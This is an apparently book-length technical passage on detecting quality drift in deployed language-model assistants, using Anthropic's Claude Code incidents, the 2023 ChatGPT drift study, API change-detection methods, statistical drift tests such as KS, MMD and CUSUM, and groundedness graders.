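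In this example, slicing by server reduces the number from 47,000 to 410, even though most requests on those servers belong there and get normal answers. Slicing by route, the combination of request type and server type, leaves only the misrouted requests, so ten are enough. If staff find at least three failures in those ten, they have strong evidence of a fault, because normal traffic would produce that result only about once in 87 tries.

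This works only if the logs record which server handled each request and engineers think to separate the traffic that way. With hundreds of servers and request types, they also need a stricter threshold to avoid constant false alarms. For this fault, they could skip grading and count the short requests that reach the long-context servers, since a healthy system should have none.

At 16%, the fault would be easy to detect by comparing the whole service before and after August 29. But a canary comparison might show no difference if both groups' requests passed through the same faulty routing.

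### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Early the next year, users complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. In mid-April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described developers' suspicions that Anthropic was deliberately saving computing power. The company denied degrading its models to cope with demand. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it traced the complaints to three product changes; the models' weights had not changed.

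On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium because long thinking had sometimes made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

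On March 26, engineers released a change meant to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, the program deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

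The third change, on April 16, was an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task required more, 100 words in the final answer. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing a regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

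Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks that evaluation contained. If it had 500, and the prompts with and without the line led to different results on 20% of them, the standard error of the difference would be two percentage points, so a three-point drop on one model could be chance. The same drop on two models is stronger evidence, but both were presumably tested on the same tasks, so the two results aren't fully independent. Withdrawing the line still had little downside compared with the risk of keeping it.

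Outside evidence supports the users' complaints but doesn't settle the cause. Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chip company AMD, analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that Claude had begun to edit files after reading less of the surrounding code. Nolan reports that she dated this shift from late February to early March, so part of it may have come before the first of the three changes. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data because the program had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning.

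### Missing conditions and narrow tests

Adding test questions to the gate would not have caught the misrouting, because no number of questions can reveal a misconfigured server if they all go to correctly configured ones. Nor would more questions have caught the bug in idle sessions, since an automated test normally runs without an hour's pause. To expose such faults, a company has to run its existing tests under more of the conditions that customers meet.

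The brevity instruction was different because Anthropic tested the model under the right conditions, with the new prompt in place. The original tests missed the problem because they didn't measure whatever the instruction made worse. Running the same tests on every server would have missed it too, so the company needed to test a wider range of tasks.

Some faults can't be assigned to one group. The stray Thai characters appeared only on misconfigured servers, but Anthropic also lacked a check for unexpected characters and has since added one. The lower reasoning effort belongs to neither group, because the tests showed a loss and Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to users.

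Anthropic has promised changes that match both gaps. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, and it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also have a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which a new version runs for a while before wider release. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

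### Fixed questions sent through the live system

Continuous evaluation of this kind uses fixed prompts with known answers. The appliance company could send these prompts through the live assistant every hour, by the same route as customers' questions. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in what customers ask can't explain a drop in the score. The likely causes are the system, the grader or a company policy that has changed since someone wrote the answers. Engineers can also read every test conversation without breaching anyone's privacy, which would have helped Anthropic.

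The test questions have to reach each part of the system. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, there is a 45% chance that none of 100 test questions will. Sending some directly to every server group is better. Suppose the company has 50 groups, sends each one 20 questions and raises an alarm if any group gets six or more wrong. If failures are independent, a healthy group with a 5% failure rate would trigger the alarm about once in 3,000 rounds, and a faulty group with a 50% failure rate would trigger it in 98% of rounds. Each round takes 1,000 answers across all 50 groups, compared with 47,000 per group in the canary example. Direct tests bypass the routing software, so the company also needs to send some questions by the ordinary route.

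*PRISM* (2026) describes a tool that reruns a deployed assistant's full test suite every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, the tool treats this as drift and drafts a corrected prompt for a person to review. This can find a lasting change within 24 hours, but a language model's outputs vary from one run to the next. With 100 tests that each pass 99% of the time, at least one will fail on 63% of days even if nothing has changed. A team should therefore repeat a failed test several times before editing the prompt, because an unnecessary edit may introduce a new fault.

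### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

Fixed questions are especially useful to a company that rents its model from a supplier. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that suppliers can change weights, safety policies or serving software without changing the address customers send requests to. It proposes that customers run their own gate before adopting an update, which requires the supplier to keep the old version available while they test. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the customer can only discover the change afterwards. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the supplier's published test results may then describe a model it no longer serves.

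The best-known attempt to measure such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without any editing fell from 52% to 10%.

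The first version of the study used only prime numbers, and GPT-4's score fell even further. *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem* (Confino, 2023) reported a drop from 98% to 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the drop reflected a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability. They tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Guessing this way requires no arithmetic, but on a test made only of primes it gives the March version a nearly perfect score and the June version almost nothing.

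Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in their revised version, which produced the figures of 84.0% and 51.1%. This may not fully answer the objection, because most composite numbers are easy to recognize. About 67% of those between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A program that called these composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had avoided this shortcut by using only composites without small factors. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way, and Chen and colleagues found its reasoning mostly sound in eight answers they read closely. But their test can't distinguish a model that checks for divisors from one that looks at the last digit. In June, GPT-4 answered "composite" nearly 99% of the time, which scores about 50% on a balanced test.

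The coding result has a simpler explanation. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, and the automatic judge rejected them. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version wrote correct programs for 35 of the 50 problems (70%), compared with 26 (52%) for the March version, so GPT-4's coding had probably improved.

The formatting change was still a failure for a company that passes the model's output straight to other software. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behavior can disrupt a product as badly as a loss of capability. Scoring each answer twice, once as the company's software receives it and once with harmless formatting removed, can help distinguish the two. If only the first score falls, a small change to the software or prompt may fix the problem.

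Average scores can also hide how many answers have changed. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of those changes are ordinary randomness. Chen and colleagues measured this randomness for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey by running each version twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers changed between March and June. Without this baseline, a team can't tell how much of a difference comes from the update.

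### Cheaper ways to detect a supplier's changes

Later studies have not always measured this baseline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on changes in deployed models and finds that none of it states the smallest change its method could detect. One of the studies it cites tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

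Running a full benchmark often enough to catch such changes is expensive. DailyBench, which regularly tested five hosted models, stopped after 40 days because of the cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper method that works without scoring answers. It sends the model the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests and tests whether the averages have moved by more than usual.

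In experiments on deliberately altered models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its main advantage is cost. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test of 100 algebra questions. Its accuracy was not clearly better than the algebra test's. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method scored the altered one higher 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the algebra test, with wide margins of error on both. The researchers also monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months and found likely changes at several providers, including nine across 14 models at Fireworks.

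Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the hosted models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, report token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* therefore presents a method that needs only the model's output. The method sets the model to always choose its most probable token, then searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for most probable. On such a prompt, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same token.

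The method samples five of these prompts three times each. If the tie on a prompt still holds and both tokens are equally likely, all three samples have a 25% chance of matching. The chance of a match on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000, so that result is strong evidence of a change. Over 23 days of monitoring 53 hosted models, the researchers found eight lasting changes. A provider's public log confirmed one of them, in which requests for one Mistral model had begun to go to an entirely different one. Another log entry may explain two more.

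These methods detect changes but don't show whether answers have become worse. New chips or a faster serving program can trigger the same alarm as new weights. The appliance company could run the cheap check every hour and rerun its 1,000 held-out questions only when the check finds a change. The company should also send some ordinary-looking questions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize specially constructed prompts and send them to the original model while serving customers a cheaper one.

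### How many incidents go unnoticed

Users' complaints, rather than an automatic alarm, led Anthropic to investigate in both 2025 and 2026. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitor raised an alarm and people discovered the fault through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

The 53% figure is a poor estimate of how often real systems fail silently. The abstract refers to 50 real-world incidents, but 14 are composites that Bajaj constructed and left out of the 53%. The other 36 come mainly from court documents, regulators, company reports and the press, so they are unusually severe. A fault that an alarm caught within minutes would rarely reach a court, and a fault that nobody ever noticed can't be on the list. Some cases don't involve language models, including the British Post Office's accounting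 system, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people. Even if the 36 were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 36% to 69%.

Bajaj labeled every incident herself. Pandey relabeled 20 of them and agreed with her on all 20, but he received only the definitions of the fault types, so his agreement doesn't confirm which incidents were silent. Bajaj also cites Pandey's study of failing AI agents, a connection she discloses. She treats failures of the evaluation system itself as silent by definition, and without those five incidents the silent share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

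Bajaj found that none of the four infrastructure incidents in her sample was silent, and she concludes that ordinary monitoring of error rates is enough to catch such faults promptly. Anthropic's misrouted requests are a counterexample, because the wrong servers returned worse answers instead of error messages and the fault lasted for almost a month.

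## How drift monitors work, and why stable traffic does not prove correct answers

A drift monitor compares customers' recent conversations with those in the reference window, so it can detect changes in what customers ask about. Fixed test questions can reveal a change in the assistant, but they miss these changes. For example, if the company starts selling a coffee machine, none of last year's test questions will mention descaling.

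The company can run separate comparisons on the questions, the retrieved articles and the answers. If only the retrieved articles have changed, engineers should check the search index first.

### Turning conversations into numbers

Statistical tests compare numbers, so software first has to convert each conversation into numbers. Simple features include the number of words in a question, its language and the number of articles the search returned. To capture meaning, a team can use an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a separate model computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "How do I get rid of limescale?" and "What does the descaling light mean?" share almost no important words, but their embeddings should be similar.

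A monitor can detect only changes that affect the numbers it tracks. If customers start asking about coffee machines instead of kettles in questions of the same length, the word count won't change. The embeddings will, but those of "You have 30 days" and "You have 14 days" may be very close because both sentences are about the same topic.

### Comparing old and new traffic

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time, such as question length. For every possible length x, software calculates the share of questions with at most x words in each window. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares:

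D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|.

If 60% of the questions in the reference window have at most 20 words, but only 50% of this week's questions do, the gap at 20 words is 0.10, so D is at least 0.10.

An embedding may contain 768 numbers, and separate KS tests would miss changes in how they combine. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It uses a similarity function, called a kernel, that equals 1 for two identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart:

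MMD² = average similarity within the old window + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the windows.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 within last month's questions, 0.42 within this week's and 0.38 between the two sets. MMD² is then 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.06. To test whether chance could explain this value, software mixes all the questions, splits them at random 1,000 times and recalculates MMD² for each split. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the splits give a value of at least 0.06.

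The MMD result depends on a distance scale that sets how quickly similarity falls as items get farther apart. Engineers often set this scale to the median distance between items. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that the median worked well in experiments with synthetic data, but that a scale one quarter as large made MMD much less likely to detect real drift.

A team can also train a classifier to tell old conversations from new ones, then test it on conversations it hasn't seen. The usual score, called AUC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random new conversation as newer than a random old one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Engineers can read the conversations that the classifier most confidently labels as new to see what has changed. But a change that affects few conversations has little effect on the score. If 5% of this week's questions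 concern the coffee machine and the rest are unchanged, even the best possible classifier will score only 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested these methods on personal records with 14 columns, such as age. To measure false alarms, the simulation first ran for 30 days without any change. It then shifted people's ages by up to 20 years. The classifier raised an alarm at an AUC of 0.6.

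| Method | Days with a false alarm, 50 records a day | Days with a false alarm, 200 records a day | Highest share of drift days detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS test | 0.4 of 30 | 0.2 of 30 | 90% |
| MMD | 0.4 of 30 | 0 of 30 | near zero |
| Classifier | 3.0 of 30 | 0.4 of 30 | 46% |

The KS test had an advantage because the change affected only one column, which it measured directly, while MMD combined all 14. Singh attributes MMD's failure to its default kernel settings. A new topic in customers' questions would usually change many of an embedding's numbers at once, so the ranking may not apply to text. The false-alarm counts may also be unreliable, because Singh writes that a stricter threshold correcting for multiple tests greatly reduced them, but the detailed results list the same counts with and without the correction.

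### How traffic volume affects significance

A difference is statistically significant if chance would rarely produce one as large. For two windows of n items each, the KS test's 5% threshold is approximately

D = 1.36 × √(2/n).

The threshold is about 0.086 with 500 questions per window and about 0.006 with 100,000. Suppose the share of questions with at most 20 words rises from 60% to 61%. With 100,000 questions per window, this difference of 0.01 is clearly statistically significant, even though it probably doesn't matter to anyone.

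The test can miss a serious change that affects only a small share of traffic. If the coffee machine accounts for 5% of this week's questions and nothing else has changed, the true gap between the two curves can't exceed 0.05. With 500 questions per window, the test will usually miss a gap that small, even if the assistant gets every descaling question wrong.

Credit-scoring teams often use the population stability index, which has the opposite weakness of giving false alarms when samples are small. The index sorts values into bins, such as age groups, and combines the changes in each bin's share into a single number. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the index exceeds 0.2, whatever the sample size. In Singh's simulation, this rule gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 of them with 150, and on none with 300 or more. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone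 produces an average index of about 0.18, so at least one of 14 columns will almost always exceed 0.2.

The company would do better to decide how large a change would matter and then collect enough data to measure it. For example, it could ignore any D below 0.05 and compare 5,000 questions per window, for which the chance threshold is about 0.027. Even so, the size of an input change is only a rough guide to harm. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes two classifiers that learned from different features of the same data. The same shift left one unaffected and made the other fail completely. Similarly, a rise in descaling questions could cause no errors if the assistant has a good article on descaling, but many if it doesn't.

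The formula also assumes that items are independent and that ordinary traffic is the same from one window to the next. Real traffic varies between weekdays and weekends, so past traffic is a safer basis for the limit. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) set the limit this way for models that estimate how likely a prompt is to be unsafe. Leong ran a KS monitor on 50 streams of scores without any change, recorded the highest D in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those values. Using the highest D from each stream accounts for the monitor's repeated checks.

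The monitor then detected 86.8% of deliberate changes without also raising an alarm on a matching unchanged stream. With windows of 100 prompts, detection took about 40 prompts on average. The test was fairly easy, though, because the reference prompts were benign and most of the new ones were harmful. Leong also points out that the test measured changes in the scores, not losses of accuracy. On mixed traffic more like a live service's, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the limit on representative traffic.

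### Adding up small deviations

A test that looks at each day separately can miss a small but lasting change. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the 1950s that adds up daily deviations from normal. Each day, software calculates

new total = max(0, old total + today's rate − normal rate − allowance).

The allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. Good days reduce the total, but never below zero, so a good month can't offset a later decline.

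Suppose 5% of answers normally fail, the allowance is 0.5 percentage points a day and the limit is 3 points. If the failure rate rises to 6%, each day adds 6 − 5 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. The total reaches 3 points on day six and exceeds the limit on day seven. A monitor that alerts only when a single day is two points above normal would miss this change. But if the failure rate rose only 0.4 points above normal, CUSUM would miss it too, because the rise is within the allowance.

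This calculation leaves out random variation. If the fault is a badly formatted order number, software can check all of a day's roughly 14,300 conversations. The measured failure rate then has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, and the alarm will usually go off within about a day of day seven. If people have to judge the answers, the company can check only 500 a week, or about 71 a day, and the standard error rises to 2.6 points. With the same settings, random variation would then cause a false alarm roughly once a week.

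By a standard approximation, raising the limit to about 20 points would reduce false alarms to roughly one a year, but the monitor would then take about a month to detect the rise from 5% to 6%. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes this tradeoff between false alarms and detection delay as the central problem of change-point detection, the branch of statistics that includes CUSUM. The company can shorten the delay without causing more false alarms by checking more conversations.

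### Choosing the reference window

The previous four weeks are a convenient reference because they reflect new products and seasonal changes, but they also adjust to a slow decline. Suppose the failure rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 points every week. The average of the previous four weeks is always 0.25 points below the current rate. A monitor that raises an alarm at a difference of 0.5 points will still not have raised one after a year, when the failure rate has reached 10.2%.

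A fixed reference from the start of the year would reveal the decline in week six, when the difference is 0.6 points. Likewise, a gate that compares each candidate only with its predecessor lets small losses accumulate. But a fixed reference will also cause an alarm every December, when customers ask about Christmas deliveries, and every week after the coffee machine goes on sale.

The company can use both a rolling reference window to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect slow decline. It should replace the fixed window only after people have checked a sample of answers from the new period. Otherwise, an engineer who resets the window to stop repeated alarms may include a fault in the reference that later traffic is compared against.

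Weekly retraining makes it harder to choose a reference for the answers, because each release may change their wording or length on purpose. If the company builds a new reference from the first days after every release, the monitor will compare the new version with itself, so a fault that was there from the start won't show up as drift.

### A refund period that changes without a trace

The company shortens its refund period again, from 30 days to 14. It updates its terms of sale but forgets the help article. Customers ask the same questions as before, the search returns the same article, and the assistant still gives the old 30-day period, which is now wrong.

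No test on the logs can reliably detect this change. The argument has four steps:

1. The monitor works only from the logs, which contain the questions, the retrieved articles and the answers. Word counts, embeddings and similarity scores all come from these records.
2. The logs have the same probability distribution whether the refund period is 30 days or 14, because the customers, the search and the model behave in the same way.
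3. A monitor is a rule that converts logs into an alarm or no alarm. If two situations produce logs with the same distribution, the rule has the same chance of raising an alarm in both.
4. If the policy is still 30 days, that chance is the false-alarm rate. It must therefore also be the chance of an alarm when the policy has changed.

If α is the false-alarm rate, then

P(alarm | 14 days) = P(alarm | 30 days) = α.

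A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 5% chance of raising an alarm after the refund period changes, and any such alarm would be a coincidence. More traffic and better embeddings don't help, because the third step applies to every rule. A grader that reads only the logs doesn't help either, because the logs contain no information about the new terms.

In concept drift without input drift, the correct answers change but the inputs do not. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this "real drift" and concludes that a monitor without labels can detect only a change in the inputs or a change in both the inputs and the correct answers. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) also treats a change in the correct answers alone as impossible to detect from unlabeled data.

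The second step is the weakest. Customers may hear about the new policy and start asking whether the period is really 14 days, which would change the logs. But the monitor would then be detecting the customers' reaction, which may come late or involve only a few people.

### What assumptions can recover

A company can sometimes estimate accuracy without new labels if it assumes something about how the correct answers have changed. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that some assumption is necessary for classifiers, which are models that assign each input to a category. Even with complete knowledge of the old labeled data and the new inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy unless the assumptions leave only one possible relationship between inputs and correct answers.

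One common assumption, called covariate shift, is that the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same. Suppose the assistant gets 60% of warranty questions and 92% of all other questions right, and warranty questions rise from 5% of traffic to 20%. If the accuracy on each group stays the same, overall accuracy falls from

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 92% = 90.4%

to

0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 92% = 85.6%.

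The company can calculate this loss without checking any new answers. It can't use the method for a topic missing from the old data, such as descaling, because it has no old accuracy figure for that topic. In the refund example, the assumption is false, so the estimate would stay the same while customers got wrong answers.

Another assumption, called label shift, is that categories become more or less common but the members of each look the same as before. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses dengue fever as an example. In an outbreak, more patients have the disease, but the typical temperature and white blood cell count of a dengue patient don't change. A monitor can therefore detect the outbreak from these measurements before doctors confirm the diagnoses.

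The same unlabeled data can imply different accuracies under the two assumptions. Suppose 10% of messages about a toaster report a real fault. Of these, 80% mention smoke, and so do 10% of the other messages, usually because of burnt toast. Software that marks every message mentioning smoke as a fault report correctly classifies 89% of messages. The next month, the share of messages that mention smoke rises from 17% to 31%.

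If the change is label shift, real faults have risen to 30% of messages, and the software is now right 87% of the time. If it is covariate shift, a message that mentions smoke is still a real fault report only 47% of the time, and the software is right 82% of the time. No one can tell from the messages alone which figure is correct. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

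Average Thresholded Confidence is a practical method for estimating a model's accuracy on new data without labeling it. The method first uses labeled examples to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of predictions above the threshold equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 90% of these examples, the method picks the threshold that 90% of its predictions exceed. If 84% of predictions on new data exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

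This worked well on some natural changes. The estimates were off by about 1.6 percentage points on average for a model that classified Amazon product reviews, but the average error was between about 7 and 18 points for image classifiers given new subtypes of familiar objects. The appliance company would find the method harder to apply because free-text answers, unlike a classifier's predictions, don't come with a single confidence score. Even if they did, the score for an answer giving the 30-day refund period would be just as high after the policy had changed.

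Gradual changes sometimes leave more evidence than sudden ones. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* describes a case where the inputs look the same at the end as at the start, but their correct labels have changed. Comparing the inputs in the first and last windows shows no difference. With enough windows in between, a monitor may be able to follow each category as it moves. This doesn't work for a sudden change, such as a refund policy that changes overnight, because there are no intermediate stages to follow.

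### Signals from outside the logs

The simplest way to catch the outdated refund article is to compare dates. If the company revised its terms of sale on Monday and last edited the help article a year ago, a short program can mark the article for review. Someone first has to record which articles depend on which policies. Staff may end up reviewing some articles that are still correct, but they can catch an outdated one before a customer receives a wrong answer.

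Complaints can provide later evidence of wrong answers, for example when a customer returns a kettle on day 20 and is refused a refund. If she complains to the refunds team, her complaint may never appear in the assistant's logs. The company can link the complaint to the assistant by recording which refused refunds followed a conversation with it.

Labels can reveal the error directly if the people who check answers know the new rule. Reviewers who rely on the old help article will mark "30 days" as correct. Labels may also arrive late. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes a simulated stream of 100,000 items with three sudden changes. When labels arrived 10,000 items late, the detector found the changes about 10,000 items later. The delay also lengthened the periods in which the model got fewer than half of its two-way choices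 right. The appliance company would handle 200,000 conversations during a two-week delay.

### Evidence from monitoring practice

Published work concentrates on changes that can be detected without labels. Shifts in inputs and predictions were among the most frequently monitored properties in the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed. Only two sources covered concept drift, in which the correct answers change, and one of them describes CDSeer, a research prototype for older kinds of machine learning. That count probably understates what existing monitors can detect, because any system that compares predictions with later outcomes will also record a drop in accuracy when the correct answers change. But 15 sources reported that such outcomes were late or unavailable, and only eight offered ways to deal with the problem.

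There is little evidence of how well these monitors work in live systems. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported tests in live production. The evidence is especially thin for generative models, where 33 of the 50 sources were tool websites. Naveed and colleagues also list two unsolved problems, excessive sensitivity at production scale and drift in the meaning of language-model outputs.

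### Monitoring accuracy in long conversations

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether monitors could detect a decline within a single long conversation. In each of 100 turns, a simulated user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question about the current state. A program calculated the correct answer to each question. The study ran 30 conversations each with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

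When the models received the full conversation history, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even when the questions didn't get harder. In a second set of runs, a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, and accuracy averaged between 65% and 71% from turn 21 onward.

Measures that didn't require the correct answers barely reflected the decline. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Its coherence score, which drops when consecutive reasoning steps contradict each other, fell from 0.54 to 0.47. A model can reason consistently from a wrong stock count, just as the support assistant can consistently quote an outdated article.

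The full-history conversations also had no period of stable accuracy to use as a reference, because accuracy started falling at the first turn. Şenol therefore tested drift detectors on the conversations with correct summaries. The questions changed in difficulty on a schedule in 18 of each model's 30 conversations, and didn't in the other 12.

A CUSUM detector was developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models. It caught a scheduled change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. The detector used the correct answers, so missing labels can't explain the missed changes. It also couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34.

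After seeing these results, Şenol tried a CUSUM that used the first 30 turns as its reference. When it used the correct answers, it detected changes in 13 to 15 of the 18 conversations per model, but it also raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged conversations with Llama. When it used the coherence score instead, it detected changes in only 5 to 8 of the 18.

A single conversation also contains too few answers to reveal a moderate decline. If accuracy is p₀ before a change and p₁ after it, the smallest drop that a one-sided 5% test on n answers can detect with 80% power is approximately

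(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / √n.

With an initial accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 turns, the smallest detectable drop in accuracy is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 points for six conversations together and 5 points for 18. The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points. Repeated checks need stricter thresholds, which make detection harder.

Combining six conversations at a time let CUSUM detect all three types of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two unchanged groups for comparison, and one of Gemma's gave a false alarm. The experiments also used tasks with exact answers and models well behind the current leaders. Even the hardest questions were too easy to test a newer model, Gemma 4 31B.

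The appliance company can combine thousands of conversations, but only answers known to be right or wrong count toward the sample size in the formula. If 5% of answers normally fail, the 500 answers the company's staff check each week are enough to detect a rise to about 7.6%. The other 99,500 conversations help detect a fault only if it also changes something software can measure.

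## Groundedness monitors and the errors of automated graders

The appliance company's staff can check only 500 answers a week. An automated grader can check all 100,000 for groundedness, because it needs only each answer and the help articles the search returned. Engineers can then chart the share of unsupported answers and set an alarm on it. But the grader makes mistakes, and a change in those mistakes can also change the charted share.

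### Checking one answer

A customer writes that the lid of her eight-month-old kettle has cracked and asks whether the warranty covers it. According to the article the search returns, kettles have a two-year warranty that covers manufacturing faults but not damage from a fall, and customers claim by uploading a photo and a receipt. The assistant replies: "Your kettle has a two-year warranty, so the cracked lid is covered. Upload a photo and your receipt, and we'll send a replacement within five days."

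A groundedness check has four steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into claims that a reader could check separately. It also replaces pronouns, since nobody can check "it covers the lid" without knowing what "it" refers to.
2. Software finds the passage in the article that is closest to each claim.
3. The grader reads each claim with its passage and decides whether the passage supports it fully, partly or not at all.
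4. Software combines the verdicts into one score.

| Claim | What the article contains | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle has a two-year warranty | The same statement | Full |
| The warranty covers the cracked lid | Covers faults, but not damage from a fall | Partial |
| The customer claims by uploading a photo and a receipt | The same statement | Full |
| A replacement arrives within five days | Nothing about delivery | None |

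The score depends on how the company combines these verdicts. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a public evaluation that gives full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. With these weights, the reply scores 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. FACTS Grounding, one of the benchmarks in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), fails an answer if any claim lacks support. The strict rule makes sense for the kettle, because a customer who relies on the five-day promise won't care that the other claims were accurate.

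The grade also depends on the unit of text being checked. Upadhyay and colleagues check whole sentences against the documents they cite, so the reply's second sentence, which combines a supported instruction with an unsupported promise, would count as partly supported. *Verify with Caution* (2025) notes that some small graders accept only short inputs, so software has to feed them long documents in pieces. A supported claim that depends on two distant sentences may then look unsupported.

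Under the strict rule, long answers fail more often. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) split 170 model-written answers into claims and found an average of 11.3 per answer. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of supported claims, and its errors are independent. It will fail about 4% of fully supported answers with four claims, but more than 10% of those with 11. A candidate that writes longer answers can therefore look less grounded than the incumbent when it isn't.

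### What a high score leaves out

The check compares an answer only with the retrieved articles, so a wrong answer can get a perfect score if it matches an outdated article. The promise to deliver replacements within five days also counts as unsupported, even if the company does deliver them that quickly.

Missing information doesn't lower the score either. The reply about the kettle never mentions that the warranty excludes falls, which the customer needs to know. Upadhyay and colleagues measure completeness separately. They list the facts that a good answer should contain, mark some of them as vital, and calculate the share of vital facts that the answer fully covers.

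An answer can also be fully supported but useless. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company faced challenges. The benchmark therefore also checks whether each answer addresses the request, and counts those that don't as failures.

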